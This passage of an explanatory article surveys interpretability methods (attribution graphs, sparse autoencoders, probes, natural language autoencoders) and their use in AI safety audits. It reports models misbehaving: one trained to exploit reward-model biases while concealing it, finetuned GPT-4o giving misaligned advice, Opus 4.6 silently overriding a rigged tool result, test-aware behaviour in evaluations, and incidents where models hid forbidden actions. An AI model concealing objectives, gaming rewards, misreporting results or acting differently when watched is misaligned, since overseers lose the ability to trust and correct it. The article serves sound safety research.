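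Attribution assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate until the feature reaches zero. Suppose L rises with the feature up to an activation of 3 and then levels off. At an activation of 4 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, although removing the feature would have a large effect. In the Claude 3 Sonnet case studies, attribution correlated at 0.8 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for activation strength. This is good enough for researchers to use attribution to shortlist features, which they can then check by ablation.

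One case study used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model completed with "Sacramento". Bryant played for the Lakers in Los Angeles, California, whose capital is Sacramento, but the prompt doesn't name the team, the city or the state. The features with the largest effects included ones for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals.

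The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would have missed both. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were in the top ten by attribution, but only three were in the top ten by activation.

The researchers also asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the model began its answer with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, along with one for rivals and competitors, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. So attribution had picked out features the model needed to answer the first question, not just any features related to Bryant.

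Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, they mainly found features for the words in the prompt or the answer, with no interesting steps in between. They suspect that the model did most of the computation for those prompts before or after the middle layer, the only one their dictionaries cover.

### Tracing how features affect each other

Attribution ranks features by their effect on the answer, but it doesn't establish whether the Lakers feature led to the California feature or both came directly from Bryant's name. Circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, is meant to recover these links between features.

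The method starts with a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLPs. The transcoder only approximates the MLPs' outputs, so the researchers add the differences back as error terms for the prompt they are studying. They also fix attention at its values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms.

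An attribution graph shows these contributions as links. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of a Texas feature, the link between them has a strength of 1.2. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes with little influence on the answer. They then group the remaining features with similar meanings and similar links into "supernodes" by hand.

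For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers grouped features into supernodes for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin". One path ran from Dallas to Austin through Texas and another ran directly, so the model seems to have combined a two-step inference with a shortcut. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles the experiment that replaced China with Nigeria in Gemma 2 2B, except that a computer proposed the candidate groups in that experiment.

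The graphs explain only part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among those successes. When Anthropic's researchers ran a replacement model without adding the errors back, it chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they also don't show why the model moved information from one word rather than another, which may be the most important step for some prompts.

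Researchers who group features by hand can more easily fit them to an explanation they already have in mind. Suppose a graph has 40 features left after pruning: 15 about Texas, ten about capitals and 15 with labels that make no sense. A diagram of the first two groups would look like a complete explanation even if the other 15 features accounted for half the influence. The California replacement is good evidence that the Texas group can determine which state the model uses, but a group with five more or five fewer features might have passed the same test.

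Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this kind of risk with a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The problem seen with SAEs for random Pythia models also affects causal analyses, which can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For supernodes, a simple version would be to give people some graphs with the feature labels shuffled. If they still came up with convincing stories, the fact that the original story was convincing would be very weak evidence for it.

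An account meant to hold for every prompt faces a separate problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that two features can have a strong connection in the model's weights even if they never interact on real text. These connections arise because many features share the same small residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of them went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. An attribution graph avoids this problem by including only features active on one prompt, but someone reading the weights directly could mistake such a connection for part of a mechanism. Co-activation counts can help by downweighting connections between features that rarely fire together.

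### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Tracing how a model names the capital of Texas is a convenient test because the right answer is already known, but in safety work researchers may not know what they are looking for. To practise for this, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it.

The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. The model also exploited biases that this stage had never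 rewarded, so it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit of a model with a hidden objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was or how the model had learned it. Three found it, using SAE features, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team did not find it; they could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

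This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it is hard to tell how much the features contributed. The successful teams had several tools, and access to the training data was a big advantage. Four teams were also too few to compare the tools one at a time.

A later experiment by Bricken and others at Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that lacked them. The SAE may therefore have helped largely by finding incriminating training data. That is less of a problem for a developer, who already has the data, than for an outside auditor who doesn't.

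In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication with its training datasets, so other researchers can now try their own tools on a similar model.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

OpenAI's researchers studied a harmful change that, unlike the objective planted in the audit, nobody had intended. In "emergent misalignment", a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o finetuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly.

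In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 requests in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and finetuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers to them. Finetuning on wrong answers made the model misaligned whichever field they came from, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The same happened with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the finetuning wasn't simply undoing that training.

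To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and finetuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation rose the most after finetuning. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

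The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, and several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the finetuned models suppressed their misalignment. The model may have learned to imitate toxic characters from ordinary text, and finetuning on bad advice may have made it act like one. This explanation fits the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy", after the researchers rewarded the model for wrong answers.

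Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is unsurprising. It is stronger evidence that the same features also affected misalignment in models finetuned on quite different subjects. Rises in the features' activity also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, in some cases with a single prompt, and sometimes appeared before misaligned answers showed up in testing. These results come only from the models in the study, and a model that became misaligned in some other way might not use the toxic persona feature at all.

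Further finetuning on about 200 examples of good answers was enough to suppress the misalignment in a model finetuned on insecure code, and this didn't require the features. The features explain why finetuning on bad car advice would lead a model to suggest bank robbery, and they may offer a way to notice the change early.

Ranking features by how much their activity rises can miss a feature that is only slightly more active but has a large effect on the output. In a follow-up, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution to look for the features behind misaligned answers (*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*).

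### Feature evidence in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has mostly used features in its cards as one piece of evidence among several.

A major question about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was whether it behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's interpretability team compared SAE features at different stages of training and found that some of the features whose activity on the test prompts had grown most concerned fake or suspicious content. Steering the model against such representations increased misaligned behaviour in some tests, so good results in those tests depended partly on the model representing the situation as fake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later used this work as the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*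 (2025).

Researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, they asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, and rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, before it used the tool. These features influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's result did.

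The graph supports the fairly innocent explanation that the model had already worked out the answer and used its own result. That explanation doesn't excuse the model for not mentioning the conflict, since the system prompt had told it to report results accurately. A signal of deception appeared when the model gave its answer, but not earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

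### Comparisons with probes and prompts

None of these cases shows that features were the best tool. The obvious alternatives for detecting a known concept or steering towards it are a linear probe, a direction found by subtracting average activations, and asking the model in the prompt.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on Gemma 2 in *AxBench*. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. The difference between average activations was among the best methods for detecting concepts. SAE features were not competitive at either task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on SAE features and on raw activations for 113 classification datasets. They deliberately included conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as few examples or wrong labels. The SAE probes performed better on some datasets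 but had no consistent advantage.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's team similarly found that a probe on raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes restricted to a few SAE features. The raw-activation probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. Training the SAE on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the tests of step-by-step encoders on Gemma 2 2B, raw activations also did slightly better than ordinary SAE features.

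Agents that audit models for hidden behaviour have tended to do best with tools that generate varied prompts and process the answers. Tools for inspecting the model's internals sometimes help, but less.

Defenders of SAEs have replied that some of these tests chose the wrong features. A feature can respond to a concept in the text without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers should select features by their effect on the output. In their tests, this made steering two to three times as effective, about as good as methods trained on labelled examples. The objection partly applies to *AxBench*, which mostly matched features to concepts by their automatic labels, but not to the probe studies, where training on labelled examples had already picked out the most useful features.

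A second reply, from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), is that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts and less so for acting on known ones. This seems largely right. A probe has a legitimate advantage because it learns from labelled examples and can use the whole activation, including whatever the dictionary misses, but someone has to supply the labels. Nobody auditing the model with the hidden objective could have trained a probe for "exploits known biases of reward models" before suspecting that this was the objective. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers could rank their 2.1 million features without first guessing that a toxic persona was involved.

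An SAE isn't much use for discovering unknown problems if it only finds a concept when its training data contains the right documents, as in the follow-up to the hidden-objective audit. Simple methods can also be enough, even in a difficult investigation. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a case in which more ambitious methods were useless but the difference in activations between one pair of prompts worked. Such differences usually did worse than features in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, but only in cases where steering with a feature had already worked.

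### Describing an activation in words

Even when an SAE finds the right features, someone still has to interpret a long list of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a reason to try a different approach. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, then tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone.

It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads the description and produces a vector. Training tries to minimise

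‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector and ĥ is the rebuilt one. This is the same squared error as in an SAE, but text takes the place of the list of active features. Since small changes to weights don't produce smooth changes in text, the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the open version, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to the best reconstructions.

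This error can be low even if the text is false or unreadable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started training from plain copies of the model, the descriptions were nonsense. They therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

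The parts could have learned to encode information in the wording or order of the descriptions rather than in their ordinary meaning. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

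They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and so on, and steered the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the other lines were odd, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

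In the same model's audit, NLAs helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote in it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which independently confirmed the explanation. An unsupervised tool was useful here because nobody would have known to train a probe for this.

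### False details and awareness of being tested

NLA outputs regularly contain false claims about the model's input text. The output for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred on several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

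These errors are easy to catch because the researchers have the original text, but a claim about what the model believes is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers and counted an answer as "aware" if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test.

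By this measure, the model showed test awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic either lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it.

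That is reasonable evidence that NLAs detect something related to test awareness, but the rates themselves mean little. If a description wrongly mentioned a test on one token in 1,000, about 5% of answers would count as aware with 50 sampled tokens and about 10% with 100. Two cases in 50 are also too few to estimate the background rate precisely, since the true rate could easily be 1% or 10%. On a test that invited the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

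### The hidden-objective audit with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model trained to get high scores from reward models. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented Oxford documents, and gave an AI agent different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that it was exploiting documented biases of reward models.

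| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the objective | No reliable improvement |
| First stage only, with the Oxford documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| Both stages | More agents succeeded | No reliable improvement |

The agents did better in the middle row's condition than in the last row's, although they had less data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the second stage, apparently because they expected the problem to come from there.

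In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the NLA described this as an example of a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA mainly helped agents make that connection. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

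This comparison favours NLAs, but less clearly than it appears from the table. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents, so the verbaliser could draw on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation. An SAE starts without that knowledge. This may not matter for an audit, since the knowledge came from the audited model, but it does matter for the claim that the description reports what was in a particular activation. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after deciding that the earlier rules undervalued it.

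The choice of layer also made a big difference. The output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor new to the model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Simpler tools are also worth keeping because they need less computation. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the initial training on summaries. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires generating about 5 million tokens, so researchers can only examine selected parts of long conversations. SAEs and probes use so much less computation that it might be practical to run them on every token. They are also less able to introduce false details, because they only apply simple operations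 to the activations. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the researchers checked this with an attribution graph.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on them directly. Nanda said the team had spent much of 2024 improving mediocre measures of reconstruction in its SAE work without learning whether SAEs were useful.

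Anthropic's team, which had done the most to promote dictionaries of features, described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has given more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

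Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's thinking happens internally, developers need to monitor its activations.

Another reason is that models have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, since attempts to improve alignment often carry over poorly to new situations.

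These arguments are mostly about urgency, and they would hold even if a complete decomposition were possible in the long run. An investigator who needs to explain a cyberattack this month can't wait for a dictionary with billions of features. The change also fits the results of the past two years. Features have been most useful when researchers had a specific behaviour to explain and could check the answer in some other way, as in the toxic persona and rigged calculator cases, which didn't require a complete catalogue.
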